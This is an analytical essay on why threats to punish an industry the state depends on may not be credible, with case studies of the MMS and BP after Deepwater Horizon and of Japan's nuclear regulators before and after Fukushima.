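# Credible enforcement against a strategic industry that the state subsidises and relies on

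## Why a threat to punish an indispensable firm may not be believed

Governments regulate many industries that they also subsidise, buy from or rely on for tax revenue. Offshore oil, nuclear power, aircraft, banking and arms are old examples. Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a newer one. Rules for such an industry ultimately depend on a threat to punish firms that break them, and the threat has little effect if the firms have good reason to think the government could not tolerate the consequences of carrying it out.

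Suppose a navy buys the engines for all its ships from one manufacturer, and inspectors discover that the manufacturer has been falsifying its test records. The law allows the government to bar the firm from public contracts for several years. That would hurt the manufacturer badly, but it would also leave the navy without engines or spare parts, put thousands of people in one region out of work and deprive the treasury of the firm's taxes. The minister who has to sign the order can see all this, and so could the manufacturer's managers when they decided how much honest testing to pay for.

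The state in this example depends on the firm for products, jobs, tax revenue, credit or expertise, so it would be seriously harmed if something disabled the firm. A penalty's collateral cost is the harm it does to the state and third parties rather than to the offender. Even a lawful and severe penalty is a credible sanction only if the firm expects the enforcer to carry it out when the time comes, either because doing so will then be in the enforcer's interest or because the enforcer doesn't control the decision.

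Excluding a firm from new government contracts is called suspension when it is temporary and debarment when it lasts longer. Prosecutors have milder options. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a criminal charge, put it on hold, and drop it if the firm meets agreed terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they agree not to pursue the charge in return for payments and reforms, usually with little or no court supervision. A regulator may also impose a growth cap, which lets a firm keep operating but forbids it to expand its assets or output until it has fixed a stated problem. The agreements and the cap leave the firm in business, which is much of their appeal to a government that needs it.

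### Capture, a second goal, and dependence

When a regulator goes easy on a large firm, people usually blame regulatory capture, meaning that the industry has steered regulation towards its own interest and against the public's. The idea owes most to *The theory of economic regulation* by the economist George Stigler (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", because firms can profit from the state's power to coerce. He thought that established firms would usually prefer a bar on new rivals to a subsidy, the most obvious favour to ask for, because new rivals would claim a share of any subsidy. American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies through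 1968, and their regulator had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since 1938. A state that shields incumbents from entry has fewer firms to turn to when one of them misbehaves, so capture can make the state more dependent on the firms it has to punish.

Later economists examined how influence works. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the empirical work as well as models based on revolving doors (staff moving between regulator and industry), lobbying with information, and coercive pressure.

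Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that observers diagnose capture far too quickly. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging it should therefore give a contestable account of the public interest, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. A letter often cited as evidence of capture does not meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to share the railroads' view in time. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter contains a prediction by an interested party and proves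 nothing about what the commission later did. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it.

A regulator may also be lenient because the legislature gave it a dual mandate, which requires it to promote an industry, or earn revenue from it, as well as police it. Officials can be loyal to the statute and still hesitate to punish the industry, because the statute gives them conflicting goals. This can happen without any action by the industry, in which case there is a conflict of interest but no capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

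When the state depends on a firm, even an official who cares only about the public's welfare can find that a penalty would do more harm than good. This can be true when the statute is clear and the official's agency has no task except enforcement.

A regulator may fail to punish a firm because it is biased towards the firm or because punishment would do too much collateral harm. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) models a regulator who must decide whether to make a firm dismantle an old oil platform. The work is worth v to society and costs the firm c. An honest regulator orders it whenever v is at least c. A captured regulator gives the firm's profit a weight of 1 + α instead of 1, and so orders it only when v is at least (1 + α)c. To represent dependence, suppose instead that the regulator is honest (α = 0) but the order also does collateral harm K, perhaps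 by interrupting fuel supplies. The regulator then orders the work only when v is at least c + K. With invented figures of v = $120 million and c = $100 million, either a bias of α = 0.5 or collateral harm of $30 million stops the order. An outside observer sees the same inaction in both cases, but the captured regulator's inaction costs society $20 million, while the honest regulator's saves it $10 million. Replacing the officials would help only if bias is the cause.

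In practice the two are hard to distinguish, because a firm gains from exaggerating K. Stigler gave the example of American quotas on imported oil, which raised what consumers paid by $5 billion or more a year. The official reason for the quotas was that the country needed a domestic supply in case of war. Stigler remarked that oilmen would laugh at this, and that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply, since the treasury would have kept the profits from excluding imports. A claim of dependence is factual, so the state needs to check it against the alternatives it has, how long they would take to arrange and what they would cost.

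### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Dependence on a firm does not by itself explain why the state cannot announce a harsh penalty in advance and rely on never having to use it. The explanation comes from a macroeconomics paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a plan that is best when a government makes it can stop being best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unforeseen has happened and the government's aims have not changed.

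"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses on it, but once people live there, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people believed that the government would never build them, nobody would settle there. But people can work out that the government will prefer to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but a government that always allowed this would get fewer inventions.

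The examples rest on a two-period model in which people act in the first period partly on what they expect policy to be in the second. The best overall plan therefore takes account of how later policy affects earlier conduct. A policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period ignores that effect, because the earlier conduct has already happened. The two choices agree only if later policy had no influence on what people did before, or if what they did before makes no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott call the policy that is best at each moment "consistent", even though it is the worse policy in their examples. They stress that a policymaker can weigh the whole future correctly and still go wrong, because no mechanism makes later officials count the effect of their choices on earlier expectations. The problem arises even if people can't forecast policy perfectly, as long as they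 have some idea of how officials will respond.

The same reasoning applies to a safety breach as to the houses. Before the breach, the threat of a severe penalty is useful because it changes what the firm does. Afterwards, the penalty cannot undo the breach, and imposing it would still cause collateral harm. Managers who foresee this will discount the threat from the start.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a related expectation, that the state will cover a firm's losses. A firm that expects this has less reason to avoid losses. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) relate the idea to other problems of commitment over time and note that it is widely used to study market economies as well as socialist ones. Waiving a penalty resembles a rescue because in both cases the firm takes a risk expecting somebody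 else to absorb part of the cost if it goes wrong.

An enforcer has a reason to punish after the fact because it will face other cases. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, distinguish specific deterrence, which keeps an offender from offending again, from general deterrence, which dissuades other firms. A regulator with hundreds of firms to police can accept a loss from punishing one of them to protect its reputation. This motive is probably weaker in a concentrated industry. Closing a firm down yields no specific deterrence, since there is no firm left to deter. If only two competitors remain, the closure can deter few others, and the state now needs both of them more than before.

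### Penalties that escalate in steps

Regulators usually have options between ruining a firm and letting it off. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only if the firm keeps refusing to respond. A later article, *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, describes their model as arguably the most influential account of regulatory enforcement in recent years. One argument for the pyramid is that persuasion costs the regulator less than punishment. For example, a mining inspectorate that punishes at every turn will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

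Whether a firm complies also depends on its motives. In *The Benign Big Gun*, the chapter that sets out the argument, Ayres and Braithwaite draw on Braithwaite's interviews and observation in several industries. For-profit nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers gave reasons such as "because it is the law". Executives of large corporations cared about their firm's reputation even where bad publicity had done little financial damage. Treating such people as crooks can turn them into opponents. But Braithwaite also found that when firms are motivated by money, they exploit a regulator who only uses persuasion. Some firms may therefore still comply when a threat is not credible, but their compliance depends on goodwill, and the regulator has no credible threat to fall back on if that goodwill runs out.

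For the calculating firm, Ayres and Braithwaite rely on the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to exploit the other although both do better by cooperating. Scholz recommended tit for tat: the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes, then forgives once the firm complies again. This recommendation depends on the regulator doing better by punishing a cheat than by tolerating it. A state that relies on the firm may be harmed more by punishing it than by tolerating the cheating. The game is then closer to what theorists call chicken, and a firm that cheats first can expect the state to back down.

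Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators can rely more on persuasion when the penalties available to them are more severe and more varied. When the firm is indispensable, variety is safer to rely on than severity, because a very severe penalty adds nothing to the regulator's persuasion if the firm is sure it will never be used.

### Two conditions and an example

All this reduces to one condition for the firm and one for the enforcer. Let p be the chance that the enforcer detects a breach, q the chance that the enforcer then carries out the penalty, S the firm's loss if that happens, and g the firm's gain from the breach. A firm that weighs only money complies if

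p × q × S ≥ g.

The enforcer, for its part, carries the penalty out only if the future compliance it protects is worth more than the collateral cost.

The relevant q is the firm's own estimate of how likely the enforcer's condition is to hold. It is rarely zero or one, because managers cannot know exactly how much a future minister will value setting a deterrent example, or how angry the public will be. The state's dependence on the firm mainly lowers q, but it may also lower p where inspectors need the firm's engineers to explain what they are looking at.

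An enforcer cannot always make up for poor detection by raising S, because q tends to fall as S rises. The penalties that cost a firm most tend to be the ones that halt its production or close it, and these have the highest collateral cost. Raising S increases the expected penalty only if q falls by a smaller factor than S rises. If q falls by a larger factor, the expected penalty shrinks and the harsher penalty deters less.

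The figures below are invented. The firm gains $100 million from a breach, and the chance of detection is 0.5. The last column shows how likely the firm must believe the penalty is for it to deter a breach.

| Penalty | Firm's loss (S) | Chance of being carried out (q) | Expected cost (p × q × S) | q needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence revocation | $10 billion | 1% | $50 million | 2% |
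| Fine | $150 million | 90% | $67.5 million | impossible |
| Growth cap | $500 million | 60% | $150 million | 40% |

Only the growth cap has an expected cost greater than the firm's gain from the breach. Moving from the fine to the cap more than triples the firm's loss and cuts q by a third, so the expected cost more than doubles. Moving from the cap to revocation multiplies the loss by 20 but divides q by 60, so the harshest penalty deters least. The fine is credible but too small. Even if the firm were certain to pay it on detection, its expected cost would be $75 million, still less than the gain from the breach.

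The threat of revocation only narrowly fails to deter. If the firm put the chance of revocation at 2% instead of 1%, the threat would be just strong enough, and nobody can measure a manager's beliefs that precisely. A firm may take even a remote threat of closure seriously if it cannot rule out a minister who is reckless or cornered by a public scandal. Whether the harshest penalty deters least therefore depends on how steeply q falls as penalties get harsher, and the main evidence on that is what enforcers have done. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a severe penalty that no one has ever imposed may be one that every firm believes in or one that no firm does. The most informative cases are those in which an enforcer had proved a breach, had a severe penalty available, and had to choose whether to impose it.

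## Offshore drilling: the Minerals Management Service and BP

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed eleven workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. The US government needed BP. *Will BP lose large government contracts?* (Federal News Network, May 2010) reported that the company was the largest oil producer in the Gulf's federal waters and the largest supplier of fuel to the Defense Department. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) policed BP's drilling, but also leased it the seabed and collected the government's share of the oil.

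### Three jobs in one agency

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982. Its leasing staff auctioned tracts of seabed and did well when companies bid high and drilled soon. Its royalty staff collected a share of what the companies produced, so they did well when oil flowed. Its inspectors enforced the safety rules, and doing that properly sometimes required halting production, which reduced the revenue the other two groups brought in. MMS therefore had a dual mandate to raise revenue and enforce safety. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to break up the agency a month after the blowout. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he considered its three missions distinct and conflicting.

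In daily work the jobs were more separate than this suggests. The royalty staff worked mostly from Lakewood, Colorado, and the inspectors from district offices near the Gulf. The department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found different kinds of misconduct in the two groups.

The 2008 findings concerned the royalty-in-kind programme, an office of about 60 people that took royalties in oil instead of cash and resold the oil. The programme brought in nearly half of MMS's revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. oil agency scandal unfolds* reported that its staff thought of themselves as part of a commercial enterprise to which government ethics rules did not apply. Two employees had accepted gifts on more than 135 occasions from four large oil and gas companies. The programme's director had taken over $30,000 from a consulting firm for marketing the firm to oil companies, according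 to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2008). But the Inspector General told Congress that most of the programme's employees had taken no part in the misconduct and perhaps knew nothing about it (Devaney, 2008, *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney*). Because the staff involved sold oil, their conduct is evidence of how commercial work can weaken ethical standards in a government office, but only indirect evidence about safety.

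The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report* (May 2010) describes misconduct by MMS inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana. Inspectors admitted to accepting meals and entry to shooting contests, and two had flown to a college football game on a private plane. One had told an oil company employee by email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In June and July 2008, an inspector carried out four inspections where Island Operating Company was the operator while he was negotiating a job with the company, and he later took the job. This episode contradicts the covering memo, which dates all the misconduct to before 2007, although gift-taking did fall sharply after MMS dismissed a supervisor for it in January 2007. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

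Leniency could be worth money to the companies because MMS gave "safe awards" to those with the fewest violations and penalties in each district. Winners used the awards in their marketing. Island Operating won the Lake Charles award in 2004.

Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence before calling this capture. The email suggests that one inspector would have spared his friends, but it doesn't show how far enforcement in the Gulf departed from the public interest. MMS did impose fines totalling $572,500 between 2004 and 2009 on platform owners who used Island Operating. The Lake Charles manager offered a more ordinary explanation. Almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and they had hunted and fished since childhood with the people they now inspected. This easy movement between industry and government worried the acting Inspector General most, but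 she accepted that MMS relied on hiring people with industry experience. The state depended on the industry for expertise, which probably made it less likely to detect breaches. Moving the royalty collectors to another building would not have helped, because the people who understood platforms would still have come from the oil companies.

### Did combining the jobs cause the failure?

Interior's main remedy was nevertheless to separate the agency's functions. By 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management ran leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement ran inspections, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected royalties. Salazar had already ended the royalty-in-kind programme, according to the Interior Department's 2010 *Salazar* statement.

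In 2011, the national commission that investigated the disaster also found that housing leasing and safety regulation in one agency had created dangerous conflicts of interest. It recommended separating them, according to NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental group. The commission also blamed Congress and several administrations for leaving MMS short of money and trained engineers. Six years before the blowout, a consultant reported that the device meant to seal a well in an emergency might fail in deep water, but MMS ordered no changes, according to the Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010).

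In *Structured to Fail?*, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan (2017) disputes the idea that combined functions were to blame. He examines three disasters for which critics faulted an agency's conflicting tasks: the Gulf spill, the financial crisis, and the meltdown at Fukushima. After Fukushima, Japan too separated nuclear regulation from promotion. Using statistics on government agencies, a detailed study of offshore regulation before the spill, and a formal model, Carrigan concludes that keeping conflicting tasks in one agency can sometimes be better than dividing them, partly because divided agencies have to coordinate. For example, leasing a tract in very deep water creates work for the inspector, who may know things about drilling there that should have affected the lease.

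The facts about MMS give this argument some support. If royalty collection had corrupted safety inspection, we would expect a link between the two, such as shared staff or pressure on inspectors to keep oil flowing. The Inspector General's reports describe no such link. In Lakewood, staff took gifts from the companies they traded with, and in Lake Charles, inspectors took gifts from old friends and prospective employers.

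Political pressure is a rival explanation, and a Cato Institute review presents it as one of the book's main themes, alongside organisational design. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, argues that when MMS sped up the permit for BP's well, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected of it. If so, a separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure from the same members.

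There are reasons to doubt Carrigan's conclusion, however. The distance between Lakewood and the Gulf helps rule out royalty collection as an influence on safety oversight much more than it rules out leasing. Leasing and inspection belonged to the same branch of MMS, so the same managers had to decide how much delay a safety concern justified. Agency structure also matters under political pressure. A director responsible for both leasing and safety can give in to Congress without anyone outside the office knowing. If the head of a separate safety bureau objects to a lease, the disagreement between the two agencies is harder to hide.

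The accident record can't settle the matter, because blowouts on this scale are so rare that a decade or two without one is little evidence about either arrangement. MMS lasted 28 years, and its successors have existed for about 15. On the available evidence, Carrigan is probably right that collecting royalties did not cause the failure. There is a weaker case that combining leasing with safety regulation did not cause it either.

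In 2026 the Interior Department reversed half of the split. On 10 July the Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new agency of that name. The order leaves royalty collection with its separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. It dismisses the conflict between leasing and safety on the ground that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, not to how MMS was organised. This is Interior's own reading, and it does not address the commission's question of why the regulator had not stopped those companies. The order therefore recombines the two jobs that the commission wanted separated, while the conflict it still guards against, over royalty collection, probably did less harm.

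The order cites duplicated management and administration as a reason for the merger and says that all existing safety regulations remain in force. It also says the merger will advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, the offshore industry's trade association argued that having two agencies administer one statute can produce inconsistencies and delay. Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that Democratic lawmakers had asked for an investigation of the plan two days before Burgum signed the order. People who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill also warned of safety problems, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.

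Matthew Giacona, the new agency's first acting director, was also acting director of the leasing bureau at the same time (Mondaq, *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*, 2026). Within seven weeks of the order, Patteson's *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (2026) reported that he was joining the oilfield services company. In 2010 the acting Inspector General had worried about how easily inspectors moved between government and industry, and Giacona's departure suggests that directors can move as easily.

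### Excluding a supplier the Pentagon relied on

Reorganising the regulator did not punish BP, but the government could do so with fines and criminal charges. It could also exclude the company from new contracts and leases, a kind of sanction that the Pentagon has since used against an AI supplier. Suspension and debarment are meant to protect the government from irresponsible contractors, but they also severely penalise a firm that sells a lot to the government and burden the agencies that have to find another seller.

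Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already considered a ban on BP, after an explosion at one of its refineries in 2005 and an oil spill in 2006, but the agency dropped the idea. Jeanne Pascal, the EPA lawyer who reviewed the case, said that the military's wish to keep BP was an insurmountable obstacle, the Center for Public Integrity reported. *EPA Sends a Message With BP Suspension*, by POGO, a group that monitors government contracting, dates the decision to 2009 and also attributes it to the Pentagon. In that fiscal year the military awarded BP 26 contracts worth $2.2 billion, nearly 12% of its fuel purchases, according to CNNMoney (2010). So a year before the blowout, BP's managers had good reason to think that q, the chance that an enforcer would carry out this penalty, was low.

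BP remained eligible for new federal contracts for two and a half years after the blowout. White House lawyers began to consider debarment in May 2010. In July the Defense Logistics Agency, the military's purchasing arm, said it had no plans to replace BP, which had by then won just under $1 billion of contracts for the year. In fiscal 2011 BP supplied 10.35% of the agency's fuel, for about $1.4 billion.

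On 15 November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts (eleven of manslaughter, two of pollution offences and one of lying to Congress) and to pay more than $4 billion in related penalties. When it entered the plea in January 2013, the EPA had already suspended BP and its affiliates from new federal contracts, on 28 November, citing a "lack of business integrity". According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA Bars BP from Bidding on Government Contracts*, the order also covered new offshore leases but did not affect BP's existing contracts and leases.

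The suspension was easier to impose than the ban that the EPA had abandoned in 2009, partly because the law required some of it. A conviction under the Clean Water Act bars a firm from federal contract work at the facility where the violation occurred until the EPA certifies that the firm has corrected the problem. The EPA applied this bar to the Houston headquarters of BP's exploration business. That part of the exclusion did not depend on anyone's willingness to confront the Pentagon. The wider suspension was discretionary, but the EPA did not itself rely on BP for fuel, and it could now cite a guilty plea.

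The Pentagon could also limit the suspension's effect on its own supplies, because federal purchasing rules let the head of an agency buy from a suspended firm after finding "compelling reasons". According to POGO, the Pentagon did this 14 times in fiscal 2009 to 2011. POGO also notes that the Air Force twice waived a suspension of Boeing's rocket-launch units. BP's first waiver came on 7 December 2012, nine days into its suspension, and covered fuel bought without a contract at airports where BP's aviation business, Air BP, was the only supplier.

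In 2013 Air BP was the only company that could refuel aircraft at a Romanian airport used for American military flights. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request* (2013) sought approval for a new three-year contract with the company, estimated at about $17.4 million. An earlier waiver allowed the agency to keep buying fuel there without a contract, but that would have cost 25 cents more per gallon, or about $1.16 million in all, and would not have guaranteed supplies in a surge. The agency's head approved the contract in August 2013. The Pentagon was thus willing to deal with a suspended firm partly to save money, but the contract was worth less than 1% of what it had paid BP for fuel in fiscal 2009.

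Elsewhere it bought from other suppliers. Three contracts that BP had won between May and September 2012, originally worth $2.15 billion, were by far the largest part of its remaining military business. Salant and Miller (2014) reported in *BP Is Biggest Loser Among U.S. Government Contractors* that the Defense Logistics Agency let them expire, when it would usually have extended them. They calculated that BP's federal awards fell from $2.51 billion in fiscal 2012 to minus $654 million in fiscal 2013, because agencies withdrew $685 million of planned orders and placed only $31 million of new ones. Three firms, based in Texas, Florida and Kabul, became the leading suppliers.

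These purchases cast doubt on the dependence that had protected BP in 2009. At the start of the suspension, the Center for Public Integrity thought that a long ban might leave the Pentagon scrambling for fuel. The suspension lasted more than 15 months, and the documented exceptions were for airports where BP had no competitor. The military may have needed BP less by then, since operations in Iraq and Afghanistan were winding down. But officials had probably also confused a convenient supplier with an irreplaceable one, which is easy to do when nobody has tried to manage without the firm.

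### How much the suspension hurt

BP treated the ban as more than symbolic. Its finance chief had said before the ban that a suspension would force BP to restructure its American operations. In August 2013 BP sued the EPA, claiming to have lost potentially billions of dollars of business, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill* (2013). The British government asked to join the case on BP's side, citing the jobs and pensions of workers in both countries in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*. Britain, which also depended on BP, was thus trying to lift a penalty that the United States had imposed.

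The suspension ended on 13 March 2014 with a five-year agreement. BP dropped its lawsuit and accepted requirements on safety, ethics and corporate governance, some of which were already in its plea deal (BP, 2014). It also had to retain an independent auditor to review its compliance every year and report to the EPA, according to Hart Energy. The EPA could take corrective action if BP broke the agreement (National Law Review, 2014). Shortly before the suspension ended, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen had argued that it had not served its purpose and should continue.

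Six days after the EPA lifted its ban on BP, the government auctioned drilling rights to more than 40 million acres of the Gulf. Scuiletti (2014) reported in *BP wins two dozen oil bids after EPA lifts ban* that the company won 24 tracts with bids totalling $41.6 million. By June, BP had a new $43 million supply contract from the Pentagon, according to Sweetcrude Reports (2014).

The suspension's direct cost to BP was small. Salant and Miller's figures overstate the loss because they record money when an agency commits it, and much of the negative total for 2013 cancels commitments from 2012. The two years together still come to about $1.9 billion. A rough upper limit on BP's lost sales is $1.8 billion, assuming that it would otherwise have kept selling fuel to the military at the 2011 rate of $1.4 billion a year and that it sold none during the suspension. At an assumed profit margin of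 5%, that is $90 million in lost profit, or little more than 2% of what BP agreed to pay when it pleaded guilty. BP could also have reduced the loss by selling some of the fuel to other customers.

The leases mattered more, because BP was producing over 200,000 barrels a day in the Gulf at the end of 2013 and expected eventually to exceed 300,000. Its chief executive had called the region central to the company for decades to come. The suspension did not affect existing wells, so it cost BP little in the first year. But each missed auction would have reduced what BP could drill later, and the EPA had set no end date. An indefinite ban would have seriously threatened the business, though a 15-month ban did not. This probably explains why BP fought so hard against a penalty that had cost it so little, and why it accepted five years of outside audits to end it.

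The suspension gave the government leverage, which the EPA exchanged for supervision of BP's conduct. It was not a heavy punishment, but it was more than the "window dressing" one energy economist had called it at the outset. An analyst quoted by Salant and Miller had suggested that the EPA might keep the ban in place until BP settled the remaining lawsuits, but the EPA lifted it before then, leaving BP free to sell fuel and lease seabed again. In 2015, the federal government and five Gulf states settled their civil claims against BP for about $20.8 billion, payable over many years. This was many times what the suspension had cost BP, and paying in instalments left the company able to go on producing.

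## Nuclear power: Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan has little oil or gas, and before the accident nuclear plants generated more than a quarter of its electricity. The agency that regulated these plants belonged to the ministry that promoted them. In 2012 Japan replaced it with a separate regulator, which has since ruled against plants that the government wanted to reopen. Those rulings are more direct evidence about organisational separation than anything that followed the break-up of the American offshore drilling agency.

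### A regulator inside the industry ministry

The old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, oversaw NISA and set safety policy, according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*. Japan therefore had a check on the ministry, at least formally.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco). NISA's officials were ministry staff who changed posts every few years, often moving to or from departments that promoted industry. They had little time to learn about reactors and good reason not to upset future colleagues. The utilities knew far more about the plants than NISA did,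 so it relied on them for information and often for judgement.

The utilities used this advantage to delay new rules. A stricter standard might force them to close plants for rebuilding, and it would help opponents who were suing them by implying that the existing plants weren't safe enough. After the government revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA asked the utilities to check their reactors again. Tepco's final report on Fukushima Daiichi was due in 2009, but the company postponed it to 2016 and NISA did not insist. According to a commentary from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, NISA was responsible for such gaps because operators must keep their plants within the licensed conditions, but the regulator must set those conditions.

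Papers that the Nuclear Safety Commission released in June 2012 document an earlier case. A 1990 guideline exempted plant designers from planning for a total loss of power lasting 30 minutes or more. Other countries were by then making utilities prepare for longer blackouts, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear power plant collusion* (2012). In 1991 the commission set up a working group to reconsider the question. Employees of two utilities, Tepco and Kansai Electric, took part.

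In October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why they need not consider long blackouts, according to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). Tepco answered that proper control of the plants would keep them safe enough and cited the reliability of emergency power sources. Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low. The commission's report included Tepco's text, and the guideline did not change. In 2011 the tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi, and most of the plant was without power for days.

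The English summary of the parliamentary report says that NISA made this request, but NISA did not exist until 2001. The error matters because the Nuclear Safety Commission, unlike NISA, was outside the industry ministry. Its secretariat belonged at the time to the Science and Technology Agency, which ran much of Japan's nuclear research programme. Taking safety policy away from one promoter of nuclear power had achieved little, because the commission's staff worked for another.

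This is much better evidence of capture than the letter to the railroad president that Carpenter and Moss dismissed, because the document that spared the industry the expense included the industry's own words. But the secretariat had asked for those words, apparently to justify a decision it had already made, so the utilities may not have had to press very hard.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

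One stated purpose of the 2012 act that created the new regulator is to end the problems of having one organisation both promote and regulate nuclear energy. The act, in a translation from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), places the authority (NRA) under the Environment Ministry but requires its chairman and four commissioners to exercise their powers independently. The minister does not control the NRA's decisions because it is an "Article 3" body, a legal form named after a clause in the law on government organisation.

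The government had first proposed a weaker status for the regulator. The Liberal Democratic Party and its ally Komeito, then in opposition, had the bill changed to give it this stronger status, as Sawada (2012) explains in *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted*. They returned to power six months later and went on to promote the restart of Japan's reactors, so they had to deal with a regulator that they had made hard to control.

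The prime minister appoints the chairman and commissioners for renewable five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator or an operators' association is eligible. The prime minister can dismiss a commissioner for incapacity or misconduct, but must first hear the NRA's opinion and obtain the consent of both houses. The government therefore cannot remove a commissioner for making an unpopular decision about a reactor.

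The act's supplementary provisions forbid NRA officials to transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power, although they allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases for the first five years. This removes most of the career incentive that the parliamentary commission had found at NISA. The act also requires the NRA to disclose the information it holds and to publish rules on donations from nuclear operators to commissioners. The NRA holds its commission meetings in public and broadcasts them online, though the act itself doesn't require open meetings, so a utility that wants a rule softened now has to ask publicly.

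Although independent, the NRA at first lacked strong inspection powers. A review by the International Atomic Energy Agency found that operators did not have to give inspectors access to data and equipment outside the regular quarterly inspections, and faced no penalty for failing to meet safety requirements (Insurance Journal, 2016). Japan introduced a new inspection system in 2020. The fines in the NRA's founding act are still very small. Lying to an NRA accident investigation, for example, carries a maximum fine of ¥300,000, or about $2,000. The NRA's leverage comes mainly from its power to decide whether a reactor may run.

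The reform also did not end the regulator's need for people who understand reactors. In January 2026 an anti-nuclear group complained in CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that the NRA was using staff seconded from companies it regulates to work on licensing. The rule against staff returning to a ministry that promotes nuclear power does not cover these secondments.

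Others think the NRA keeps too much distance from the industry. A review of the decade after the accident, published by the International House of Japan (2026), argues that the authority makes one-sided demands of utilities and discourages discussion. The review points out that the NRA's legal mission is to ensure safety in the use of nuclear energy, which presupposes that utilities can afford to use it. A regulator that avoids talking to the industry's engineers may also learn less about the plants.

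### Rulings against reactors the government wanted

The government had strong reasons to want Tepco's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant running again. It had taken majority control of Tepco in 2012 to keep the company solvent, and Tepco needed the plant's earnings to help pay for compensation and decommissioning at Fukushima. In 2017 the NRA found that two of the plant's reactors met its new safety standards. It later learned that an employee had entered the central control room using a colleague's pass and that Tepco had left faulty intruder detectors without adequate backup. In April 2021 the NRA banned Tepco from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible.

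The following year Prime Minister Fumio Kishida named the two reactors among those he wanted back in service. The NRA kept its ban until December 2023, when it was satisfied with Tepco's improvements to security. The ban lasted 32 months, even though the state, as Tepco's owner, stood to lose from every month of delay. Like a growth cap, the ban let the NRA punish Tepco more severely than a token fine would have, without ruining it.

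In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Japan Atomic Power Company restart the second reactor at its Tsuruga plant because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the NRA's first outright rejection under the post-Fukushima rules, which forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault. The review had taken nine years, and the NRA had interrupted it twice after finding that the company had rewritten some geological records and made mistakes in others.

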